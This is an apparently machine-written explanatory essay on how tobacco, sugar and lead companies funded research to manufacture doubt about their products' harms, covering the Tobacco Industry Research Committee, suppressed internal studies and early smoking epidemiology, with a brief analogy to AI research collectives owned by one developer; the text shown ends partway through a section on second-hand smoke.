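# How the tobacco, lead and sugar industries funded science to create doubt, and what this suggests about AI research owned by one developer

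## How a sponsor can mislead without faking data

For much of the twentieth century, tobacco, lead and sugar companies paid scientists to study the harms of their own products. Some of the research was sound, but a good deal of it made the harms look less certain than the rest of the evidence suggested. In 1965, for example, the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group, offered Harvard nutritionists money to review research on diet and heart disease, with half payable only once a journal had accepted the article. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) reports that the review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of coronary heart disease and played down the evidence against sucrose, or table sugar. The payments came to about $48,000 in 2016 dollars, PBS reported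 after Cristin Kearns found the letters in a Harvard library. A literature review contains no new data to fake, but it can mislead by giving too little weight to some of the existing evidence.

A sponsor is a company or trade body that pays for research and stands to gain or lose from its results. Industry pays for an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and corporate money has helped many fields advance. Sponsorship becomes a problem when the sponsor has a stake in one particular answer and also influences how scientists reach it.

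### Four things a sponsor can control

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviews 68 works on corporate influence over science and finds the same broad strategies in eight industries, from alcohol to pharmaceuticals. Many of these strategies involve controlling which questions scientists ask, how they design their studies, what gets published and who speaks for the science. In a hypothetical example, a company sells floor varnish. Breathing the fumes for years damages floor layers' lungs, but nobody has shown this yet.

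The company first gives university departments generous grants to study sawdust, mould and cigarette smoke as causes of lung disease in the building trades. All of these do harm the lungs, the scientists are good, and their papers are correct. Ten years later there is a large literature on floor layers' lungs that hardly mentions varnish. The company has shaped the research agenda, which determines which questions get money and attention and which do not. Legg and colleagues call such work "safe" research. Its methods may be sound, but its subject guarantees that no result can hurt the sponsor.

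Something similar seems to happen in food research. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, of the food-industry projects Fabbri and colleagues examined, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Those shares are consistent with sponsors wanting to distract attention from their products, but do not prove it. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites work on both sides of the dispute over how much industry ties influence academic agendas in general, and points out that much of that work relies on asking scientists, who may not notice what has influenced them.

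Now a trade union demands a study of varnish. The company pays for one that follows 200 currently employed floor layers for a year. The damage takes fifteen years to appear, and the men who already cough have left the trade, so the study accurately reports that it found no harm. Real sponsors have made comparable choices. A 2006 overview of clinical trials found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug, so they did not compare it with a rival's better medicine. Choices in the analysis can matter as much. Legg and colleagues report that after independent research linked the metal beryllium to lung cancer, scientists at an industry-funded consultancy reanalysed the data with some parameters changed. The excess of cancers was then no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance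 could plausibly account for it.

The varnish company then commissions nine more studies. Seven find no lung damage, two find some, and the company publishes only the seven. Each published study reports its results honestly, but a reader who looks up all seven is still misinformed. Withholding the other two is suppression, which means stopping, hiding or not publishing research because its result is unwelcome to the sponsor. Philosophers of science have built mathematical models of a closely related practice called selective sharing. A sponsor can also use a contract to secure the power to suppress results in advance, as when gambling companies required scientists to sign away their right to publish. Sponsors can also make favourable evidence look more plentiful than it is. For example, one trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names.

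Last, the company finds a lung specialist who already thinks the fears about varnish are overblown. It pays for his travel, introduces him to journalists and makes him director of an institute with a neutral name. He writes a competent contrarian study, meaning a study or review that disputes the prevailing evidence of harm. He believes everything he says, but the many specialists who disagree with him have no press office to publicize their views. Coca-Cola's Beverage Institute for Health and Wellness similarly issued statements about nutrition to health professionals under its own name rather than Coca-Cola's.

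Nobody in the varnish story has made up a measurement. Honest studies of any hard question reach different results, because samples and methods differ and scientists hold different views, and a sponsor with enough money can pick among them. This is also safer than fraud, because a second team that follows 200 working floor layers for a year will get the same reassuring answer as the first, while a team that tries to repeat a faked experiment may well fail and ask why. The company is still deceiving people when it hides two studies and disguises who pays the director, even though its data are genuine.

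### Relative risk and confounding

Scientists cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison as an experiment, so most evidence about tobacco, lead and sugar in humans comes from epidemiology, the study of how disease is distributed across populations. Its basic measure is the relative risk, which is the risk of disease among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 28 of every 1,000 floor layers who work with varnish develop a lung disease over twenty years, compared with 16 of every 1,000 carpenters who never touch it, the relative risk is 28/16, or 1.75. A relative risk of 1 means the two groups have the same risk, and 2 means the exposed group has double the risk.

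A relative risk of 1.75 does not by itself show that varnish causes disease, because a difference in smoking could produce the same figure. Suppose that varnish is harmless, that the disease strikes 40 in 1,000 smokers and 10 in 1,000 non-smokers, and that 60% of the floor layers smoke but only 20% of the carpenters do. Among 1,000 floor layers there will be 28 cases, 24 in the 600 smokers and 4 in the 400 non-smokers. Among 1,000 carpenters there will be 16 cases, 8 in the 200 smokers and 8 in the 800 non-smokers. The relative risk is again 1.75. This is confounding, in which a third factor, linked to both the exposure and the disease, produces or distorts the association between them. Researchers usually deal with it by comparing smokers with smokers and non-smokers with non-smokers, or by making an equivalent statistical adjustment. This works only for factors that somebody has measured,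 so a critic can always propose another. But the larger the relative risk, the stronger a hidden factor would have to be to explain it away.

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favour the sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, pooled results from 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. Standard checks of method did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did better than the others on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment. Only four papers had usable figures on harms, and these were too imprecise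 to support a conclusion.

Confounding is also a concern here, since companies may pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat its competitor Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, and in one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own maker was the sponsor. The features of trial design that Oostrom could observe explained little of this difference. Adding unpublished trials to the data explained most of it, so the largest known part of the effect comes from leaving some trials unpublished.

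Estimates of the funding effect, the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the sponsor, vary a great deal by field. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified 500 studies of meat and health and found favourable conclusions in 75% of those with meat-industry funding, against 10% of those with independent funding. They also counted looser ties, such as an author's declared conflict of interest, and calculated an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a favourable conclusion in one group by the odds in the other. It was about 23 before adjustment and about 16 after adjusting for study type and quality. The paper describes this as studies being "16 times more likely" to favour meat, which overstates the difference, since the percentages were 69% and 9%, a roughly eightfold gap. In *Conflicts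 of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of hand surgery, 46.9% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result against 37.3% of unfunded ones, a difference that chance could explain. The funding effect is only a tendency, so a reader cannot infer from the sponsor's name alone that a given study is wrong.

### Why doubt is enough

A company with a suspect product can profit from prolonging the scientific argument, even if it expects to lose eventually. Suppose a varnish earns the company $40 million a year, and a ban would end that income. Spending $2 million a year on research is worthwhile if the research has a better than one in twenty chance of delaying the ban by a year.

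Sponsors can delay action because the people who could take it usually ask for proof first. Legg and colleagues describe pesticide lobbies pushing the European Union towards rules that, according to experts they cite, would make regulators wait for definitive evidence of danger, which is often unobtainable. In the United States, the tobacco company Philip Morris did much to bring about the Information Quality Act, which lets outsiders challenge the science behind an agency's decisions. Chemical, food and fossil-fuel companies used the law to attack minor points in many separate studies that were persuasive because of their combined evidence.

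In civil lawsuits the usual question is whether the product more probably than not caused this particular plaintiff's illness, so a defendant can exploit a low relative risk. If an association is causal, exposure accounts for (RR − 1)/RR of the cases among exposed people, where RR is the relative risk. At a relative risk of 2 that share is one half. At 1.2 it is one sixth, and a defendant can say of any single plaintiff that the illness would probably have happened anyway. Tobacco companies promoted a similar threshold as a general standard of good science, arguing that evidence on second-hand smoke should be disregarded unless it showed a relative risk above 2. This makes little sense for public health. If 10 million people with a 1% risk of an illness are exposed to something that raises that risk by a fifth, 20,000 more of them fall ill.

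Doubt also shifts blame to the customer. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012), a history of the tobacco industry's tactics, argues that claims of uncertainty and missing proof lead to the idea that customers are responsible for the risk because they chose to take it.

### Honest and manufactured doubt

Scientists routinely doubt each other's findings, and early evidence of harm is often wrong. Uncertainty is honest when the evidence leaves a question open, whereas manufactured doubt is a deliberate effort to make a well-supported finding look unsettled. *The science of spin* adds that the spun version of a finding stays close enough to the truth to be hard to recognise as false. A reader can't tell from the words "more research is needed" which kind of doubt they express.

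Whether a sponsor deceived the public depends on what it knew and intended, and the best evidence of that is internal documents that contradict its public statements. Outsiders seldom see such documents unless somebody leaks them or a lawsuit reaches discovery, the stage at which a court can force a party to hand over its files. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* says outsiders can examine how tobacco companies steered their research only because millions of pages of the companies' documents became public. In a smaller example, the Sugar Research Foundation ended an animal study without publishing it after early results hinted at links between sucrose and disease. Kearns, quoted in the University of California, San Francisco release *Sugar Industry Suppressed Evidence of Health Risks of Sucrose* (2017), said the industry had "proved to itself" that sugar and starch act differently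 in the body, while telling the public that all calories are alike. "Proved" is a strong word for one unpublished project on rats, but a mismatch between internal findings and public statements is still the right kind of evidence to look for.

Documents have limits as evidence. A memo can show what one executive wanted without showing that the scientists he paid knew about it or cooperated. The surviving files also come mostly from companies that faced lawsuits, so a company's clean record may only mean that nobody has searched its files.

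Even without company documents, a reader can check whether a doubter's standards of evidence keep changing. Egilman and Billings, quoted by Legg and colleagues, describe companies that dismissed human evidence of cancer because there were no animal studies, but insisted on human evidence when animal studies were positive. An honest sceptic can usually say what result would change their mind, and accepts that result when it comes.

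### Open and captured science

Open academic science is research by many separately funded groups that publish their work and can check one another's. If one funder ignores varnish, another may pay for the study. Publication lets outsiders inspect the methods, and replication, which means repeating a study with fresh data, exposes flukes and some errors. Scientists also need to be free to say that a colleague or funder is wrong without losing their livelihoods. None of these is enough alone. Repeating the one-year varnish study would give the same result, so someone with different funding and a different idea would need to follow the men who left the trade.

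Real universities meet this ideal only in part. Academics also depend on grants, and *Scientific autonomy in the structural bubble* observes that projects are less likely to start if they do not match the main funders' priorities. Disclosure is patchy. Of the 63 meat studies with industry funding, 33 declared a conflict of interest and three declared that the sponsor had taken an active part in design or analysis. Some reforms seem to work. In 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials publicly beforehand, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after the change, although other practices were changing at the same time.

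In the extreme case, captured industrial science, a sponsor with a stake in the answer controls the research questions, publication and records. Company control of research is often not a problem. A firm that wants a better battery needs to know whether the battery works, and would lose money if a study overrated it. The varnish maker, however, would profit from an error in its product's favor. The same issue arises for a research collective, a large group of AI agents that divide, carry out and review research together, if one developer owns all the agents.

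For tobacco, lead and sugar, documents often show what the sponsor did, and we can usually trace how outsiders exposed it. It is much harder to tell whether the sponsor's actions changed anything, because we would have to know what would have happened without them. Industries spend money on many things that fail, and governments are slow for many reasons besides bad science. Better evidence than spending and delay would be a regulator who relied on a sponsored study when rejecting a limit, or a country that acted years earlier on the same facts without the sponsor's scientists taking part.

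## Tobacco companies and the evidence that smoking causes cancer

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis accounted for some of the increase, and doctors suspected car exhaust, road tar and cigarettes of causing the rest. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, had linked smoking to the disease in 1939. But most men smoked, so most male patients would be smokers whatever their illness. To show that cigarettes contributed to lung cancer, researchers had to compare patients who had the disease with people who did not.

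In 1950, two teams published case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer. In this kind of study, researchers ask people who have a disease, and similar people who do not, about their past. In London, the epidemiologist Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill had interviewers question patients with lung cancer and, for each one, a hospital patient of the same sex and age group with a different illness. The table gives their results for 649 pairs of men, counting pipe tobacco as its equivalent in cigarettes.

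| Cigarettes a day | Men with lung cancer | Comparison patients | Cancer patients per 100 comparison patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 7 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 60 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 85 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 103 |
| 25 or more | 168 | 84 | 200 |

If smoking were unrelated to lung cancer, the values in the last column would be roughly equal. A case-control study cannot measure relative risk directly, because the researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, but the odds ratio approximates it when the disease is rare. The odds ratio for smokers against non-smokers was about 14. This figure is uncertain because the study included only two non-smokers with cancer, and two more would have halved it. The steady rise from light to heavy smokers is better evidence because it is based on hundreds of men.

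Doll and Hill also checked whether their interviewers had pressed cancer patients harder about cigarettes. Some patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out to have something else, and these patients' smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group.

Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham had published similar findings four months earlier. Of 605 men with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3% were non-smokers, while 14.6% of 780 male hospital patients without the disease were. About half of the cancer patients had smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day for many years, compared with a fifth of the others.

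In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger weakened the objection that all of this was only a statistical association. They painted tar from machine-smoked cigarettes on the shaved backs of mice several times a week. Skin cancers developed in 44% of the 81 mice painted with tar, and in none of the mice painted with only the solvent used to dissolve it. The experiment showed that cigarette tar can cause cancer in a living animal, but it could not settle what happens to smokers, because the doses were heavy and mouse skin differs from human lungs. Newspapers and magazines covered the results widely that December, and tobacco shares fell.

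### The Frank Statement

On 14 December 1953, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of the biggest cigarette companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York to meet the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. This account comes from *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, an entry on Tobacco Tactics, a website about the industry run by University of Bath researchers.

John Hill, the firm's founder, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. The historian Allan Brandt writes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill and his staff considered attacking the researchers personally, or simply assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but rejected both ideas as short-sighted. They also distrusted advertising, because the public knows that advertisers want to sell something. Scientists were seen as having no such interest, so Hill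 wanted the companies to gain authority over the science itself. He told his staff to find researchers who doubted the link between smoking and cancer, especially any who had another explanation for the disease.

His main proposal was that the companies become a major sponsor of medical research. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes Brandt's observation that this "implied that existing studies were inadequate or flawed". A company that pays for more research can leave the public to infer that a finding is unreliable without having to argue against it, and looks responsible while doing so.

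The companies announced the plan on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco signed it, but Liggett & Myers did not. The signatories told smokers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that authorities disagreed about the cause, and that there was no proof cigarettes were one. They said the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They also promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to cooperate with public health officials.

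Some of this was defensible in January 1954. Authorities did disagree, and Edwin Jacob, a lawyer for the industry, later recalled that many executives expected the charges to turn out false. The remark about statistics was much weaker, because Doll and Hill had found that the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked, and few other aspects of modern life can be measured in daily amounts. The reference to distinguished authorities also misled readers, since some of the doctors the companies had in mind thought cigarettes might cause cancer and wanted more research.

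### How the Tobacco Industry Research Committee chose its science

The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to carry out the promise. Hill & Knowlton ran it from the Empire State Building, one floor above the committee's own offices. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes a Brown & Williamson information sheet from the 1960s that describes Hill & Knowlton's close involvement in the committee's affairs and calls a proper separation of functions "virtually impossible".

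In its first year the committee had about $1 million, and by most accounts it spent more of this on publicity and administration than on research. Its research budget later grew a great deal. In March 1964 the companies reorganised the committee as the Council for Tobacco Research and announced that scientists independent of the industry would set its policy. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the 1998 settlement between the companies and American states required the council to dissolve. By then it had given well over $200 million to more than a thousand scientists.

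Clarence Cook Little, the first scientific director, was a serious scientist, a geneticist who had founded the Jackson Laboratory, a centre for breeding research mice. He had also been president of the University of Michigan and managing director of the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. He had spent his career on inherited susceptibility to cancer and already thought heredity explained far more about who got it than cigarettes did, so the companies did not have to persuade him. His deputy, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, where he had been the first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

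Scientists applied to the committee for grants much as they would to a government agency. A scientific advisory board, with Little as its first chairman, judged the proposals on their merits and recommended which to fund, and grantees could publish their results. However, the companies had selected the board, and none of its original members was known to favour the view that cigarettes caused disease. Board members and their institutions could also receive grants, and two members, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, received one every year they served. In 1977 even the president of American Tobacco complained that having one person as both scientific director and near-grantee was hardly compatible with an objective programme.

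Little testified in a 1960 lawsuit that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved it carcinogenic, so such studies would waste time. He refused animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals. The committee did not sponsor epidemiology either.

Those exclusions covered every method that had produced evidence against cigarettes. The first exclusion was also circular, since nobody could prove that smoke caused cancer without studying smoke. Little had written in 1957 that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges. Researchers could not run such experiments on people, and Little did not accept experiments on mice, so it is hard to think of a result that would have met his standard.

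The money went instead to the basic biology of cancer and heart disease, including genetics, viruses, hormones and the immune system. This was "safe" research in Legg and colleagues' sense, because knowing how the body recognises a tumour doesn't help anyone decide whether to stop smoking. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the council's grantees said their research had anything to do with the relationship between smoking and health.

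Biologists in the 1950s knew very little about how any cancer starts, so a scientist could reasonably support such work in the belief that progress depended on finding out. But the companies had promised to investigate cigarettes, and they kept telling the public they were doing so. In 1958 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, announced that the industry was giving millions to "unbiased scientific research facilities to find the truth". R.J. Reynolds told newspaper readers in 1985 that it funded independent research and that the controversy remained open. In 1990 it cited the council in a letter to the principal of an elementary school in New York State, and suggested that he share the letter with his fifth-grade pupils.

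The quality of the grantees made these statements more persuasive. A reader who saw well-known university scientists in the council's annual report would assume that they were studying whether cigarettes were harmful, and that the question must therefore still be open. The grantees did not have to say anything about smoking to create this impression. Most of them believed that smoking caused serious and often fatal diseases, but the council never acknowledged this in its four decades.

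The council sometimes pressured scientists whose work addressed whether smoking causes cancer too directly. In the early 1970s, Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a council contract and found growths in the larynx that he considered cancerous. He later testified that council representatives pressed him to call them something milder, and that his funding ended after he resisted.

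### Special projects

From the mid-1960s the council also paid for "special projects", research that its scientific advisory board never reviewed. A lawyer for the companies would identify a scientist whose work might help the industry in court or before Congress, recommend a project, and seek the companies' approval, after which the council supplied the money. *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, which the U.S. Department of Justice filed in its lawsuit against the companies, traces these approvals company by company and discusses special projects alongside "witness development", the recruitment of scientists who could testify. The filing contains the plaintiff's allegations, but in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, a racketeering judgment against the companies, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) also described the lawyers' involvement in special projects, and separate accounts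 through which lawyers paid for research outside the council.

One recipient was Carl Seltzer, a Harvard researcher who argued for years that nobody had shown smoking to cause heart disease. As far as anyone can tell, he sincerely believed this. The problem was how the companies had chosen him. Ordinary grantees had at least competed on scientific merit before a panel of scientists, but funding for a special project depended on whether lawyers expected the result to be useful. A reader who saw that the Council for Tobacco Research had supported a paper could not tell which process had funded it.

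Notes from a 1978 meeting on the council's future record that company officials valued it mainly for public relations, and that it had served as a "front" on special projects. American courts generally protect confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and the Department of Justice alleged that the companies put lawyers in charge of science partly to bring research under this protection. Kessler wrote that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake", in a passage reproduced in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*.

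### What company scientists knew

Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers on smoking and cancer in 1953, the year before the Frank Statement. He concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer, and that animal tests, though inconclusive, indicated the probable presence of carcinogens in tobacco. His cautious wording roughly matched the evidence of the time. The company kept the survey to itself, and Teague later became a director of research and development there.

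Another Reynolds chemist, Alan Rodgman, spent the following years analysing the smoke of Camel cigarettes. In 1956 he wrote that it contained several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes known carcinogens, and that the company needed a way to remove almost all of them. By 1962 he was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence challenging it "scant". He also wrote that much of the department's data remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material.

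Scientists at other companies were reaching similar views. A British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada in 1958 and reported that all but one of the people his party met believed smoking caused lung cancer. A 1961 Liggett and Myers memorandum listed cancer-causing and cancer-promoting substances among the biologically active materials in cigarette tobacco. In public, the Philip Morris executive George Weissman promised in 1954 that the company would stop business the next day if it knew it was selling a harmful product. In 1957 he told tobacco auctioneers that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link between smoking and lung cancer.

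How damning this is depends on what other scientists believed at the time. The Department of Justice claimed that scientists had established the link with lung cancer by the early 1950s, but Kessler found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964 without yet producing a consensus, and that the companies recognised this growth internally while denying it in public. A later date for the consensus seems fairer to me than it does to the companies' critics, but it does not excuse the denials. An executive who said in 1957 that scientists disagreed may have been accurate, but one who said there was not a shred of conclusive evidence, while his industry's own chemists were looking for ways to take carcinogens out of the smoke, was giving the public a different picture from the one inside the industry.

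Weissman may never have seen what the Reynolds chemists wrote, which is a reason to judge each company separately where the documents allow.

Companies could also avoid inconvenient findings by not doing the experiments. The Department of Justice alleged that they had a "gentlemen's agreement" not to do in-house animal research on smoking and disease. If so, Reynolds did not keep to it strictly. In the late 1960s it had a biological laboratory in Winston-Salem, which employees called the "Mouse House", where scientists exposed animals to smoke and studied the lung damage. The company closed it abruptly in 1970, dismissed 26 people and collected their notebooks. Taking the notebooks and leaving the work unpublished fits suppression better than an ordinary budget cut, though the closure alone would prove little.

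The clearest case concerns addiction rather than cancer. Philip Morris hired the psychologist Victor DeNoble in 1980 to study how nicotine affects behaviour and to help find a substitute with less effect on the heart. He and his colleague Paul Mele let rats press a lever to receive nicotine through a tube in a vein. The rats pressed it far more often for nicotine than for salt water. Pharmacologists call this self-administration and use it to identify drugs that people are likely to abuse. Self-administration alone does not establish addiction, and DeNoble did not find physical withdrawal in his rats.

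A journal accepted the paper in 1983, but Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw it. In 1984 managers shut the laboratory and had the animals killed. DeNoble could not speak publicly about the work until 1994, when the company released him from his confidentiality agreement and he testified to Congress. Readers of the scientific literature in the 1980s would have had no sign that the experiments had taken place.

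Little promised in a 1955 television interview that the industry would immediately make public any cancer-causing agent researchers found in cigarettes. Decades later, researchers searched a government database of more than 63,000 publications on smoking and health for the names of 29 tobacco executives, company scientists and council leaders. They found fewer than 100 papers, few of which dealt with the effects of smoking on smokers.

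### Whether the council was only a front

In 1988 Lee Sarokin, a federal judge who presided over two tobacco cases, called the council "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. Philip Morris's research director had come close to agreeing in 1970, when he wrote that the industry was interested in evidence it believed denied the charge against cigarettes. But the council was not purely a hoax, because it spent decades funding competent biology by researchers who mostly thought cigarettes were deadly.

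The committee gave grants, and its staff also read the published epidemiology on tobacco and summarised it for the member companies. A dishonest operation might have passed on the few reassuring papers and left out the rest. The economist Martin Forster and his co-workers tested whether this happened. *The state of knowledge regarding tobacco harm, 1920-1964* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2006) used once-confidential industry documents to compare the summaries with reviews of the same literature by the U.S. Public Health Service and related groups. *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm* (Forster, Bowden and colleagues) applied methods from health services research for checking whether a literature review has missed or slanted the available studies.

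They found no such pattern. The committee's review of studies was unbiased and reasonably comprehensive, and from 1956 its members received summaries an average of 2.3 months after a study appeared. The committee and the Public Health Service reviewed similar evidence, but their public statements about it differed significantly.

This shows that some of the committee's work was genuine. It also makes the companies' position worse in one respect, because executives who received accurate summaries within a few months could not claim they were unaware of the literature. The distortion came later, when the industry told the public what the evidence meant. Forster and colleagues examined how the committee read other people's studies, not whether it chose its own grants fairly, and the period they covered ended before the special projects began.

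The council seems to have been a real research funder that the companies kept for its publicity value. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* describes the industry's controversy as dependent on conflicts of interest between companies and academics, which made real academics more useful to the companies than fake ones.

### The Surgeon General's report and after

By the end of the 1950s, the companies' best remaining argument was confounding. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, suggested that an inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The industry called this the constitutional hypothesis. Fisher pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins.

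Jerome Cornfield and other American scientists answered it in 1959 with a short piece of algebra. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have the trait. The relative risk that researchers observe between smokers and non-smokers will then be

(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₁) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*₀),

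which is always less than *p*₁/*p*₀, however large *k* is. To produce a relative risk of 10, the trait must therefore be more than ten times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If one non-smoker in ten had it, it would not be enough for every smoker to have it. The trait would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones, and to become less dangerous when people gave up, since their risk fell. Nobody had found anything like it. Fisher's idea was a legitimate hypothesis in 1957, but anyone who defended it after this needed to say what the trait could be.

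In 1962 Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, appointed a committee to settle the question. He let the Tobacco Institute and other organisations reject nominees, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The committee considered more than 7,000 articles. Its strongest evidence came from seven studies that recorded the smoking habits of over a million men and then tracked who died, so later illness could not affect what the men remembered about their smoking. Among cigarette smokers, 1,833 died of lung cancer, nearly 11 times the roughly 170 deaths expected at the death rates of non-smokers of the same ages. In January 1964 the committee concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men, and said that the more limited data on women pointed the same way. Kessler treated this report as marking the scientific consensus.

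In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a proposal on smoking and health that "Doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind and a way to establish a controversy. The proposal was one company's publicity plan and concerned advertisements rather than research grants, but writers often quote it as if it described the industry's whole research programme. It is still unusually direct evidence of manufactured doubt, because the executive did not suggest that the facts were wrong.

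In 1972, Fred Panzer, a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, told the institute's president that for nearly twenty years the industry's strategy had consisted partly of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought the strategy had worked in lawsuits and politics but was failing with the public, who needed "credible alternatives" to the view that smoking caused lung cancer. He proposed two. The first was the constitutional hypothesis, which Cornfield had answered thirteen years earlier. The second was that so many factors contribute to the diseases blamed on smoking that nobody could single out cigarettes.

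Panzer was well placed to judge, although he was proposing a new plan and had a motive to say that the old one was not enough on its own. The companies' record in court supports him. Smokers filed hundreds of lawsuits between 1954 and the mid-1990s, and the companies paid no damages for smoking-related disease in that time. Their lawyers could argue both that science had not proved the harm and that smokers had always known the risk. They could have made the second argument without any research programme, so doubt about the science does not fully explain the victories.

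It is harder to tell how much the industry's claims of doubt influenced politics. After the 1964 report, the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising, wanted packets and advertisements to warn that smoking could cause death from cancer. In 1965 Congress instead required a milder warning on packets, that smoking "may be hazardous", and for several years barred the commission from requiring any warning in advertisements. The word "may" suited the industry, which claimed that the link to cancer was still an open question. But legislators from tobacco-growing states held powerful positions in Congress, and they had economic reasons to protect the crop whatever they thought of the science.

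Public opinion changed slowly. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told the polling firm Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999, 92% did. In a study that Reynolds sponsored in 1970, six years after the Surgeon General's report, 68% of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" to the statement that smoking in moderation is safe. The psychologist Martin Fishbein told the Federal Trade Commission in 1977 that almost half of smokers had not fully accepted that cigarettes were dangerous.

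These polls cannot separate the effect of the doubt the industry spread from the effects of its ordinary advertising or of smokers' wish to believe that they were safe. Nicotine also kept many people smoking who fully accepted the danger. Cigarette consumption per American adult peaked in 1963 and total sales in 1981, so people did learn of the danger, but over decades. The companies kept their public position long after almost everyone else had abandoned it. As late as 1998, Philip Morris's chairman, Geoffrey Bible, said when asked that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking cigarettes.

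## Tobacco companies and second-hand smoke

A company accused of giving smokers cancer could answer that adults chose to smoke and knew the risks. It could not say this about a barmaid or a smoker's child who breathed other people's smoke. If second-hand smoke caused disease, governments had a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aeroplanes. Bans threatened sales more than warnings on packets did, because smokers can ignore a warning, while a workplace ban stops them smoking for most of the working day. By one estimate, workplace bans cut the daily consumption of people who carry on smoking by more than 20%.

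In 1978 the polling firm Roper told the Tobacco Institute that passive smoking was the most dangerous development yet for the industry's survival. It advised the industry to develop and publicise "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence that passive smoking is not harmful" (quoted in Bero, *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*). Roper recommended this conclusion when scientists had hardly begun to study whether second-hand smoke caused cancer.

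### Hirayama's study of Japanese wives

The first influential evidence came from Japan, where most men smoked and few women did. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama's *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* reported on 91,540 married women aged 40 and over who said they did not smoke. Interviewers had questioned the women and their husbands separately at the start, and Hirayama's team used death certificates to identify deaths over the next 14 years. Lung cancer killed 174 of the women. Japan's health ministry paid for the work.

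| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 a year, standardised | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker or occasional smoker | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Ex-smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

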